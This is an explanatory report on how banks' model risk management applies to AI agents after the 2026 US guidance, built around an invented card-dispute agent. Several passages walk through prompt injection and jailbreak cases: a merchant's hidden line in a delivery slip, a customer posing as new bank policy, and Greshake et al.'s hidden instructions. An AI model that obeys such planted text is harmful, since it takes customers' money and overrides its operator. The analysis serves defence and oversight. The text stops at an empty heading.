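# Extending model risk management to prompt injection, jailbreaks and feedback loops in AI agents

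## How banks manage model risk, and what an AI agent is

Model risk management (MRM) consists of the policies, tests and reviews by which a firm limits harm from wrong or misused models. Banks have developed it furthest because they use model outputs to approve loans, value securities and set aside capital. Under MRM, a bank keeps a list of its models, ranks them by how much depends on each, has people outside the development team test them, and monitors them in use.

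Banks are now starting to use AI agents alongside those models. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment. Text that an agent reads while it works can redirect it, and its output can become its own input a month later. MRM was developed for models with neither property, typically credit scorecards, which turn a loan or card application into a number.

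### Where the practice came from

By 1997 banks had used scorecards for decades. That May, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, sent bank chief executives a bulletin about problems with their use (OCC, 1997). Its examiners had found scorecards in use on products and in regions for which nobody had developed or checked them, staff without the training to monitor them, record systems that hindered testing, and too many overrides, the cases in which a lender decides against the score. Most of these problems came from how people used the models rather than from errors in arithmetic.

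Further OCC guidance in 2000 concentrated on validation, the review of whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued broader guidance covering the whole life of a model. Bankers call this guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies theories and assumptions "to process input data into quantitative estimates". A method that uses expert judgement as an input still counts as a model if its output is quantitative.

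The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gives two causes of model risk. A model may contain errors and produce inaccurate outputs, or people may misapply a sound model, for instance by using it in a market it wasn't designed for. In a news release the same day, a senior OCC economist told banks to treat model risk like any other risk by finding its sources, assessing its size and taking steps to control it (OCC, 2011).

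The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the SR 11-7 guidance in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026 with OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and its companion documents. The new guidance excludes AI agents from its scope. Banks had fifteen years to organise their model-risk departments around SR 11-7, and it remains the fuller account of what those departments do.

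### A scorecard from purpose to retirement

Suppose a bank wants a scorecard for its standard credit card. Development starts with a statement of purpose, which might be to rank applicants by their chance of falling 90 days or more behind on payments within two years. This statement defines what counts as a bad account, how long the bank must wait to find out, and which applicants the scorecard is for.

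The developers then gather past accounts. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an examiners' manual on card lending whose text dates from March 2007, puts the normal minimum at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The sample includes rejected applicants because accepted customers alone would give a biased picture of the people who apply. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so developers have to guess from the data they have, a practice called reject inference.

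The developers may start with hundreds of characteristics, and they keep the few that best separate good accounts from bad, such as past repayment, current debt and time with the present employer. They drop any that the law forbids, such as race. Each answer on the application then earns points. In a made-up example, six years with one employer might earn 40 points and six months 15. The sum is the score, and on this scorecard a higher score means a safer applicant.

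The bank picks the scale that ties points to risk. If it wants every 20 points to halve the odds of an account going bad, then

odds of bad at score *s* = odds of bad at reference score *r* × 2^((*r* − *s*)/20)

If the odds of an account going bad are 1 to 19 at a score of 660 (one account in 20), they are 4 to 19 at 620 (about one in six). The bank then sets a cut-off, the score below which it refuses credit, by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the added losses.

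A model's developers test it first. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected them to check its accuracy, try extreme input values and look for situations where it performs poorly. For the card scorecard, that could mean scoring applicants who have almost no credit history, or measuring how far a score moves when reported debt changes by 10%.

Next, people who neither built the scorecard nor gain from its approval validate it. They provide effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Standing matters as much as skill, because a validator who finds a serious flaw but cannot delay the launch has achieved little.

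The validators' work has three parts. The first is conceptual soundness, where they ask whether the scorecard's design and assumptions suit its purpose. They would check whether the sample resembles the people who will apply for this card, and whether the developers had good reasons for the variables they kept. The period the sample covers also matters. The FDIC warned that models built on data without a recession may predict poorly in one.

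Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Before launch, validators can test the model on accounts that the developers held out of the sample. Back-testing uses outcomes from a period outside the development data, and the Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept hold-out results as a substitute for it. The simplest check is to compare delinquency rates across score bands and see whether they rise as scores fall. A scorecard can pass that check and still misstate the level of risk. In an FDIC example, the expected odds at a certain score are one bad account in 20, but the bank is seeing five in 20. The scorecard may still rank accounts well, but the bank has to recalibrate it by resetting the conversion from scores to default rates.

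Monitoring starts on the first day of use. Staff check that the data going into the scorecard are still accurate and complete, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that applicants still resemble the development sample. They track overrides, because a high rate suggests that lenders have found something the scorecard misses. Bad accounts take months or years to appear, so staff also compare the scores with those of another model, such as a credit bureau's. A gap between the two gives them an early reason to investigate, though the other model may be the one that is wrong.

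The bank documents all this work and uses its model inventory, a list of its models, as the index. The scorecard's entry records its purpose, inputs and outputs, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. The entry also records limits on the scorecard's use. For example, a scorecard for prime borrowers, those with sound credit records, is unreliable for subprime borrowers, so a bank that wants to use it for them needs a new analysis as extensive as the original validation.

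The effort a bank puts into each step depends on materiality, or how much the model matters. In the 2026 successor to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, materiality combines a model's purpose with its exposure, the weight its output carries in business decisions. Portfolio size is one measure of exposure. A scorecard that decides every card application at a large lender is plainly material, while one that picks recipients for a small mailing may need little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check.

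SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, and eventually a review finds that a model is performing poorly. The FDIC suggested that scorecards are already out of date on the day they enter production, because they rely on long histories and take time to build. Moving the cut-off can limit losses for a while. When that stops working, the bank builds a new scorecard, compares both against the same outcomes, and retires the old one if the new one does better. The retired scorecard stays in the inventory for a time.

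### Four assumptions

SR 11-7 does not list the conditions under which this procedure works. The scorecard fully meets four of them, so they are easy to miss.

- The model stays fixed between reviews. Six years with one employer earns the same points in November as in March, so a validation report from March still describes the model in use.
- Its inputs are a known list of fields. Validators can vary each field, push it to its extremes and record what happens to the score.
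- Its output is a number, which they can rank, compare with a benchmark and hold against a threshold.
- Outcomes eventually show whether it was right. The borrower pays or does not, and within two years the bank knows.

*SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (Sharma, 2026), by a model-risk leader at Citigroup, gives a similar list: bounded scope, stable parameters, and decision paths that reviewers can reconstruct. Sharma says these conditions held for years across credit scoring, stress testing and market risk measurement.

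They never held equally well for every model in a bank. A card-fraud model uses the amount, place, time and merchant type of a transaction to score how likely it is that a thief is using the card. If the bank starts blocking large purchases of electronics, thieves try smaller ones, or gift cards, and the fraud in the model's training data no longer looks like the fraud on the network. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* quotes the regulator on the "rising sophistication of fraud and scams".

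A bank in this position has to refit its fraud model often, so each validation goes out of date sooner. Outcomes are also harder to determine, because the bank cannot tell whether a declined transaction was fraudulent unless it asks the cardholder. Even so, the thief can control little beyond the amount and the shop, and whatever he chooses, the model can only return a score.

### The parts of an agent platform

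Banks are bringing agents into work where the other party has far more ways to influence the system. The law firm Goodwin's note *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes the OCC's support for a "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI in core operations and customer service.

An invented example is a bank's customer-service agent that handles disputed card charges. It reads messages from customers and the documents merchants send in reply, looks up transactions, and can issue provisional credits of up to $500. These credits put money back in the customer's account while the dispute is open, and the bank can later reverse them. The agent saves case notes and retrieves them when handling later cases. Every few months, the bank tunes the agent's language model on customer ratings, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of answers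 customers rated highly more likely.

The language model at the centre of an AI agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot query a database or move money without an agent platform, which is the software around the model: instructions, tools, permissions, memory, logs and the program that runs the steps.

Suppose a customer writes to complain that a $180 pair of boots never arrived. The program that runs the steps combines the bank's standing instructions (what counts as a valid dispute, when to hand the case to a person), the customer's message and any notes in memory about the merchant into one text. It sends this text to the model, which responds with a request to use a tool, the transaction lookup. The program checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. In the next round the model requests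 the merchant's delivery slip, and in the round after that it requests a $180 credit, which the permissions allow. Finally, it writes a reply to the customer and a note for the file. The logs store the full record of the run, called the trajectory, which consists of the inputs, intermediate steps, tool calls and results.

The $500 limit in this design is set in the permissions, which are ordinary software, so a request for $600 fails however the model arrived at it. A limit that appears only in the instructions is weaker, because models usually follow their instructions but are not guaranteed to. The model also receives those instructions in the same text as the customer's complaint and the merchant's delivery slip.

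### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and feedback loops

Prompt injection exploits that shared form, using text to make an agent follow instructions its operator did not give. Suppose the merchant's delivery slip includes a line in pale type telling automated reviewers to close the dispute in the merchant's favour. If the agent complies, this is indirect prompt injection, because the agent read the text in a document.

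A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. For example, a customer might get the agent to reveal which claims the bank pays without checking by pretending the request is part of a staff training exercise. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Wells Fargo, includes jailbreak tests in the validator's review of data privacy because such prompts can draw out unauthorised information.

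Injection and jailbreaks are both prompt-time risks, meaning that they come from text a system reads while in use, and they can arise even if its model was trained well. It is not obvious which department of a bank should be responsible for them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues classify malicious exploitation of the system as a cyber-security risk, outside model risk, but they also list adversarial attack among the weaknesses that outcomes analysis should cover. Both placements are reasonable, because the pale type on the delivery slip exploits a weakness in the model and arrives by a route that security staff would normally guard.

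A feedback loop is a path by which a system's outputs change its later inputs, training data or instructions. The card-dispute agent has one through its case notes and another through customers' ratings of its replies. Either can spread errors without an attacker. For example, one mistaken note about a merchant can affect every later case in which the agent retrieves it.

### The assumptions applied to the card-dispute agent

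The agent most clearly violates the assumption that a model's output is a number. It produces a letter, a series of tool calls and a case note. The $180 credit is a number, but it is a payment rather than an estimate, so a validator has no forecast to put a confidence interval around. Generated text is also hard to grade. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that reviewers have to score it on several dimensions at once, and that randomness in how a model selects words can prevent them from reproducing an output exactly.

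The agent's inputs are also no longer limited to a known list of fields. Transaction records still have fields, but a customer's message or a merchant's document can contain anything a person can write, including instructions. A tester can't change a letter by a tenth or identify the extreme values of a delivery slip. Much of this text also comes from people with money at stake, such as the merchant, who stands to lose $180 if the customer wins the dispute over the boots.

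Whether the agent stays fixed between reviews depends on what one counts as the model. The internal numbers of the language model in this example change only when the bank tunes it or switches to a new version, so Sharma's description of agentic systems that "continuously learn, adapt, and initiate actions in real time" is too strong for it. The agent's behaviour can change much faster, because every saved note changes the starting text of some later case. An agent that a bank validates on Monday could behave somewhat differently by Friday, even if nobody changes the code. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC has told its examiners that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or third-party modifications. Sharma proposes keeping independent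 validation and effective challenge and adding more continuous monitoring.

The bank can check only some of the agent's decisions against outcomes. Some disputes end with clear evidence, such as a courier's record of a signature, which shows whether the credit was right, but many will not. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may give up over $40, and one who wrongly receives money has no reason to complain and may well leave a high rating. If the pale type on the delivery slip leads the agent to side with the merchant, the file shows a dispute closed in the merchant's favour on the merchant's evidence, just as it would in an honest case. A scorecard's bad loans, by contrast, show up in the bank's accounts whether or not anyone looks for them.

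## What bank supervisors now say about agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that does not cover AI agents. Since then the OCC has written a separate framework for its examiners, state supervisors have written another, and examiners have begun asking banks detailed questions about agents. None of these documents binds a bank as a regulation would.

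### The April guidance and footnote 3

The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) as SR 26-2, and the OCC sent the same guidance to the banks it supervises with Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance now defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software that is not based on such theories.

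A card scorecard is still a model under this definition. The card-dispute agent probably would not be one even without an explicit exclusion, because it produces letters, tool calls and case notes rather than estimates, and its $500 credit limit is a fixed rule. The language model inside the agent does calculate a probability for each possible next word, which could be an argument for counting the agent as a model, but the bank doesn't use those probabilities to estimate anything about its business.

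The agencies gave a different reason for the exclusion. In footnote 3, they exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool or system the guidance does not cover. The OCC repeated the exclusion twice in its covering bulletin but left out this qualification, so a chief executive who read only the bulletin would have missed it.

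The exclusion can also leave only part of a system covered by the guidance. Suppose the card-dispute agent looks up a fraud score before it issues a credit. The guidance covers the fraud model, because conventional machine learning remains in scope, but not the agent that reads the score.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

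The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but added in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

A bank that chose to apply the guidance to its agents anyway would find parts of it easier to use than SR 11-7. The agencies no longer ask for a review of every model at least once a year. How often a bank validates a model now depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. Validators who cannot examine a model's theoretical construction may compare the model with others instead. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime.

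The OCC withdrew several older documents on the same day, including a booklet for examiners on model risk. IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management* describes how the booklet had played down the distinction between models and other tools. Banks were to match their controls to the risk and complexity of a method, whatever they called it. IBM's example is k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into groups. A bank might not class it as a model, but using it to rate customers by risk could cause serious trouble. The qualification in footnote 3 preserves some of this idea, though the agencies give banks little help in applying it.

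In April the OCC announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including agents. Two weeks later Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked in a speech which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) reproduces the passage.

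The request had probably not appeared by mid-November, though the evidence is indirect. A Reuters report of 12 June, carried by CNA, still described it as planned. Steptoe's 16 November account of the regulatory background to the OCC's new framework listed the April guidance and the state supervisors' work, but not the request. The FDIC did publish its own request, which FedScoop covered in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The FDIC's request mentions agents among the emerging technologies, but its questions are about how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

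### The OCC's framework for examiners

Lawyers at Goodwin took the OCC's May risk report as a sign that AI guidance was coming. On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54 with a "Supervisory Framework" for what it calls "Super Intelligence", or SI.

On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for the same technologies that the law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Agencies need not revise documents they have already issued, so the April guidance still refers to AI. The legal definition, summarised in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions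 for objectives set by people, which, read literally, would include a credit scorecard.

The OCC's focus is narrower. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the framework "more applicable to generative and agentic SI" and says the April principles still apply to other models. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC acknowledged preparing the document "with the assistance of SI".

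The framework groups 16 components, each a topic for examiners to consider, under six pillars. The middle column below is based on National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The right-hand column applies each pillar to the invented card-dispute agent.

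| Pillar | What examiners consider | In the card-dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions, data and systems the bank has authorised | It may issue provisional credits up to $500 but may not close an account |
| Risk | How much harm a wrong output or action could do, and whether the bank could undo it | The bank can reverse a credit, but a customer it wrongly refuses may give up |
| Control | Safeguards such as human review, data governance and cybersecurity | The permissions block a $600 credit |
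| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | A named manager receives reports of its errors |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure | Staff can switch it off and handle disputes themselves |
| Assurance | Evidence from tests, audits and records that the safeguards still work | Testers plant instructions in delivery slips and record what it does |

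Model risk management is one of the 16 components, and Greenberg Traurig's lawyers list it under Control, alongside privacy, compliance and human oversight. If a bank made its model-risk department solely responsible for its agents, nobody would be responsible for much of what the OCC's examiners may ask about.

A bank often never learns whether an agent's decision was right, so outcomes analysis cannot always detect failures. The Purpose pillar partly addresses this problem. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that banks define an agent's boundaries in terms they can test. An action outside those boundaries may count as a control failure even if it looks reasonable. For example, suppose the log shows that an agent opened a customer's mortgage file, which was outside its boundaries, while deciding a dispute over a pair of boots. The bank can identify that breach even if it never finds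 out whether the customer received the boots.

Comparing an agent's log with its permissions can miss a prompt injection. A merchant's hidden instruction could make the agent reject a valid claim while using only the tools and data the bank authorised and staying within its purpose.

The OCC also asks examiners to check more than whether a human reviewer exists. National Law Review's account distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who watches an agent work and can step in. Both need enough time, information and authority to stop the agent. A clerk who has to approve several hundred credits in an afternoon might approve them all without examining any.

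### Prompt injection and validation at one point in time

Specialists disagree over whether prompt injection is a cybersecurity risk or a model risk, and the OCC's framework covers it as both. A second article in National Law Review lists prompt injection among the cybersecurity threats specific to AI, alongside data and model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from or the model itself. Attackers can manipulate an AI system in these ways without a conventional network intrusion, as in the card-dispute example, where the merchant only has to send the delivery slip the bank asked for.

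According to Greenberg Traurig, the Assurance pillar includes adversarial testing and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists defences against prompt injection among the framework's main themes, along with permitted-use boundaries and switches for shutting down an agent that acts incorrectly.

The framework also links the danger of an attack to the agent's permissions. An agent with credentials for internal applications can alter records or execute transactions once an attacker has redirected it. The OCC's suggested controls include giving an agent only the permissions its job needs and limiting how many actions it can take in a given period. These controls reduce the damage from a successful injection even if the language model does not detect it.

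Feedback loops fit the listed threats less well. Data poisoning is the closest match because it also puts false material into what a system learns from, but it implies an attacker, and a mistaken case note can spread without one. A bank could still examine such errors under the framework's performance monitoring or data governance components.

The OCC warns that validating these systems at a single point in time may not be enough, for several reasons. The same input can produce different outputs, so a validator who runs each test case once learns little about how often the agent fails. The system may also change soon after the tests. Many banks build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company, and that company may alter or replace it on its own schedule, which could leave the bank with a validation report for an outdated model.

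According to National Law Review, the OCC encourages banks to test whether an agent's behaviour changes over time and whether it reacts differently to similar prompts. Banks would also try hostile inputs and check for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A bank may need more frequent audits or independent challenge for an agent that changes quickly or takes consequential actions. The OCC does not specify how often to repeat the tests or how many successful prompt injections are acceptable, so each bank has to decide.

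### What examiners can do with the framework

The framework suggests many controls, but the OCC told examiners that it creates no new supervisory expectations and that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and expects to update it.

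Jones Day notes that examiners may nevertheless refer to the framework when they look at a bank's agents. Departing from it is not enough, however, for a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding that examiners expect a bank to address. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that new OCC and FDIC standards for MRAs took effect on 2 November, two days before the framework came out. An MRA now requires an actual violation of banking or banking-related law, or an imprudent practice that meets specified criteria for material financial risk.

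On Crowell & Moring's reading, the card-dispute bank's failure to test its agent with hostile delivery slips would not by itself support an MRA, though an examiner could still raise it as a concern. If injected text had led the bank to reject valid claims in breach of consumer protection law, the violation could support a finding, and the bank could not excuse itself by saying that an agent had made the decisions.

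Several law firms advise banks to study the framework closely despite its status. Banks can use it to see which subjects may come up in an examination.

### State supervisors and the questions examiners ask

State agencies, which supervise many banks as well as non-bank lenders, acted before the OCC. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents those agencies, released an AI framework. According to an article in National Law Review, its core guide for examiners contains opening questions, a list of documents to request, and procedures covering governance, inventories and newer uses such as generative AI. A work program gives more detailed instructions. Supplements for non-banks cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection, and examiners can use an optional worksheet to rank individual uses of AI.

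The CSBS describes its framework as a discretionary tool. Each state agency decides how much of it to use, so two banks with the same agent could face quite different questions if one is chartered in Ohio and the other in Texas. The framework creates no new legal requirements. In practice, it mainly makes banks and lenders show they know where they use AI, including inside products they buy.

Examiners had been asking about AI before either framework appeared. In the June report carried by CNA, people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The regulators asked whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, and who in the bank had the authority to shut it down. They also asked about vendors and subcontractors, and whether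 banks could exit the arrangement if a vendor's system had a safety breach.

By October the reported questions had become more specific to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, reports that all three federal agencies were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve actions, and whether they can trace an agent's decisions afterwards. Some questions concerned agents in cyber defence and technology developed in China. The inquiries went to smaller banks as well as large ones.

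Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither quotes any questions. They don't mention prompt injection by name, although a question about how a bank keeps an agent within its authority would cover one of the main effects of such an attack. In both months the sources said that regulators were gathering information and were not yet telling banks what to do.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors elsewhere define models differently. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later for banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model allows qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so an agent that writes letters and case notes can qualify. The PRA did not write the statement with agents in mind, and a bank still has to judge whether a particular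 agent meets the rest of the definition. The statement sets out what the PRA expects of the firms it covers, but it is not a statute.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) defines models more broadly. Its Guideline E-23, published in final form in September 2025, counts AI and machine-learning methods as models if they process input data to generate results, which need not be numbers. Under that definition, the language model in the card-dispute agent is a model, and the bank would have to consider the software around it too. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, so Canadian banks are still preparing for it in December 2026.

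In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) opened a consultation on proposed guidelines for managing the risks of AI, including AI agents. Because the guidelines cover AI rather than models, a Singaporean bank could follow them without deciding whether an agent is a model. A financial institution would identify and list its uses of AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout its life. Guidelines are not legally binding in Singapore, but MAS can consider a firm's adherence to them when it assesses the firm's risk.

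These differences matter most to a bank that runs one agent in several countries. The bank could leave the agent off its American model inventory and still have to treat it as a model in Canada. Keeping a single record that covers all jurisdictions would probably be simpler than arguing in each one about whether the agent is a model.

European supervisors' reported concerns in October 2026 were more about recovery than classification. According to Reuters, British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine recovery systems independent of their main technology. Euro-area supervisors wanted banks to map their use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way.

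### The dispute over the exclusion

The best argument for leaving agents out of the April guidance is that supervisors did not yet understand the technology. The people who spoke to Reuters in June said that AI was advancing far faster than regulators normally learn and make rules, and that formal guidance could soon be out of date. Premature guidance might also have discouraged careful trials. According to FedScoop, the FDIC said in its request for information that institutions may need flexibility to test new technologies before connecting them to critical systems, and that examiners need to distinguish controlled experiments from unsafe adoption.

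Risk categories can also be too broad, as a September essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns. In the early 2000s, the market and regulators treated all securities with the top credit rating as equally safe, whether they were corporate bonds or complicated claims on pools of mortgage debt. Putting an agent and a credit scorecard under the same label could cause a similar mistake. A bank with completed validation reports for both might overlook that the agent, unlike the scorecard, does not stay the same until the next review.

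Critics answer that banks are deploying agents while supervisors wait. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies have left bankers to work out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. It cites a finding that lawsuits in the United States related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Growth that large usually starts from a small number of cases, so the figure is better evidence of a rising trend than of the size of the losses, but the article's complaint about uncertainty doesn't depend on it.

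The critics' stronger reply is that little in the April guidance would go out of date. It recommends that banks state a model's purpose, have independent people challenge the model, and monitor its performance. These steps would still apply when a bank changes language models. Because the guidance is unenforceable, including agents in it would not have prevented a bank from trying them.

In June, two months after the guidance excluded agents, Reuters's sources said that the agencies were still relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess how banks handled AI. A bank could reasonably wonder which parts of the guidance an examiner would use, since it excludes the bank's agents.

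Defenders of the revised guidance can point to footnote 3, which leaves a bank free to adapt its existing practices. The American Bankers Association made a similar argument about existing rules in an October 2025 letter to the White House, saying that banks already faced an extensive compliance regime covering nearly all AI risks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). But the same letter asked for an update to the model risk guidance because it predated technological advances, a request that seems at odds with a revision that left out the newest technology.

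The freedom to adapt existing practices helps large banks more than small ones. A large bank with a hundred validators can assign a few of them to invent tests for agents. A bank with $5 billion in assets that buys an agent from a vendor may have no model-risk department, and the April guidance was written mainly for larger banks.

The disagreement is partly about enforcement, not just scope. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the three agencies to rescind policy changes that she said curbed examiners' powers and left banks more exposed to cyber threats. Extending the guidance to agents would not address her objection, because the guidance would still be unenforceable.

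The November framework strengthens the case for a separate document. It deals with permissions, shutdown and prompt injection, which the April guidance did not need to cover for credit scorecards. But the OCC released it more than six months after the exclusion and addressed it to examiners at the banks the agency supervises. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specific to AI. A state-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC can read it for ideas, but cannot assume that its own examiners will use it.

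The agencies' decision to exclude agents from the definition of a model is therefore easier to defend than their decision to give banks so little other guidance on them. They had good reason not to require back-tests for something like a letter to a customer, but in April they could still have told banks which parts of model risk management to keep for agents. Bowman's question in May suggests that the Federal Reserve had not yet decided.

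## How hostile text changes what an agent does

Examiners want to know what limits banks place on their agents. Those limits depend partly on how easily an outsider can redirect an agent, which follows from how a language model takes in text.

### One stream of text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of them, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

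P(next token | all tokens so far)

Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. For the card-dispute agent, that sequence includes the instructions, the complaint and the delivery slip. The agent's tool requests are generated in the same way as its other text, so if a sentence in the delivery slip shifts the probabilities enough, it changes what the agent does with the customer's money.

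Web developers had a similar problem with databases. In an SQL injection, named after a common database language, an attacker types a command into a field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname separately so that the database cannot treat the surname as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this fix does not work for language models. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model processes every token the same way, so a developer has no separate channel for the delivery slip.

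Developers can make the model less likely to obey injected instructions by marking which text comes from outside and training the model to prioritize the operator's instructions. The model learns this priority from examples, much as it learned grammar, and nothing in its computation enforces it.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker did not need to talk to the system. In one test, they put an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. It led a mock search assistant built on GPT-4 to a second instruction stored under an odd search term. They also got encoded instructions past a model and hid an instruction in a picture.

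### From the delivery slip to the loss

In the dispute over the $180 boots, suppose the merchant's slip has no courier's signature but includes the line in pale type. A person would probably overlook the line, but the agent receives it in full. Agents often receive documents through a program that extracts the text. In ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint explains that such a program passes on both hidden and visible text from web pages. If the bank's document reader works the same way, it drops the colour, and the model receives the line as plain text, just like the courier's name.

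The platform adds the extracted text to the rest of the model's input and runs the model for the next step. Without the planted line, the model would probably request a $180 credit because the signature is missing. The line makes a request to close the dispute more likely. The permissions allow that request because the agent closes disputes in merchants' favour every day. The agent then tells the customer that the merchant has supplied evidence of delivery. She loses $180, and the bank may owe her compensation if anyone finds out.

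The merchant risks little by trying this. If the line fails, he still has the slip he would have sent anyway, and he can reword the line for the next dispute. If it works and the agent saves a note that his slips are reliable, the attack carries over to later disputes.

How much an attacker can gain depends on the agent's tools. In the worst case, according to David C, the result is the same as giving the attacker direct access to them. The merchant cannot issue credits himself, but he could try to get the agent to credit $500 to an accomplice who holds a card at the bank. If the agent could also email merchants, he could try to get it to send him the customer's other transactions. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone with less. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks developers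 can reduce the confusion but cannot remove it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The merchant's attack is indirect. A customer can also attack the agent directly through the chat window, and some customers want forbidden information rather than money.

| Attack | Who attacks | Who is usually harmed | Rule broken | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | The operator | The operator's instructions | A customer types text posing as a new bank policy and gets a credit without a valid claim |
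| Indirect injection | An outsider whose text the agent reads | The user, the operator or both | The operator's instructions, and often the user's request | A merchant plants a line in a delivery slip |
| Jailbreak | The user | The operator or third parties | A ban on certain content | A customer gets the agent to explain how to forge a courier's receipt |

These categories overlap. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) cites a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a luxury car for $1 after a user told it that it was an assistant who always agrees. Collard, who works for a security-training company, treats "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. The case is a direct injection because the user replaced the dealership's instructions with his own. If the dealership had told the chatbot never to quote prices, the offer was also forbidden output, and the case is a jailbreak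 as well. But the user didn't break the kind of rule that model developers usually write, because the offer could harm only the dealer.

The label affects which test results a bank should read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests. One uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. In the other, which is harder, automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models on both. Neither result shows whether a customer could talk a bank's agent into a $500 credit, though OpenAI's separate test of users trying to override a developer's instructions comes closer.

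### How often attacks succeed

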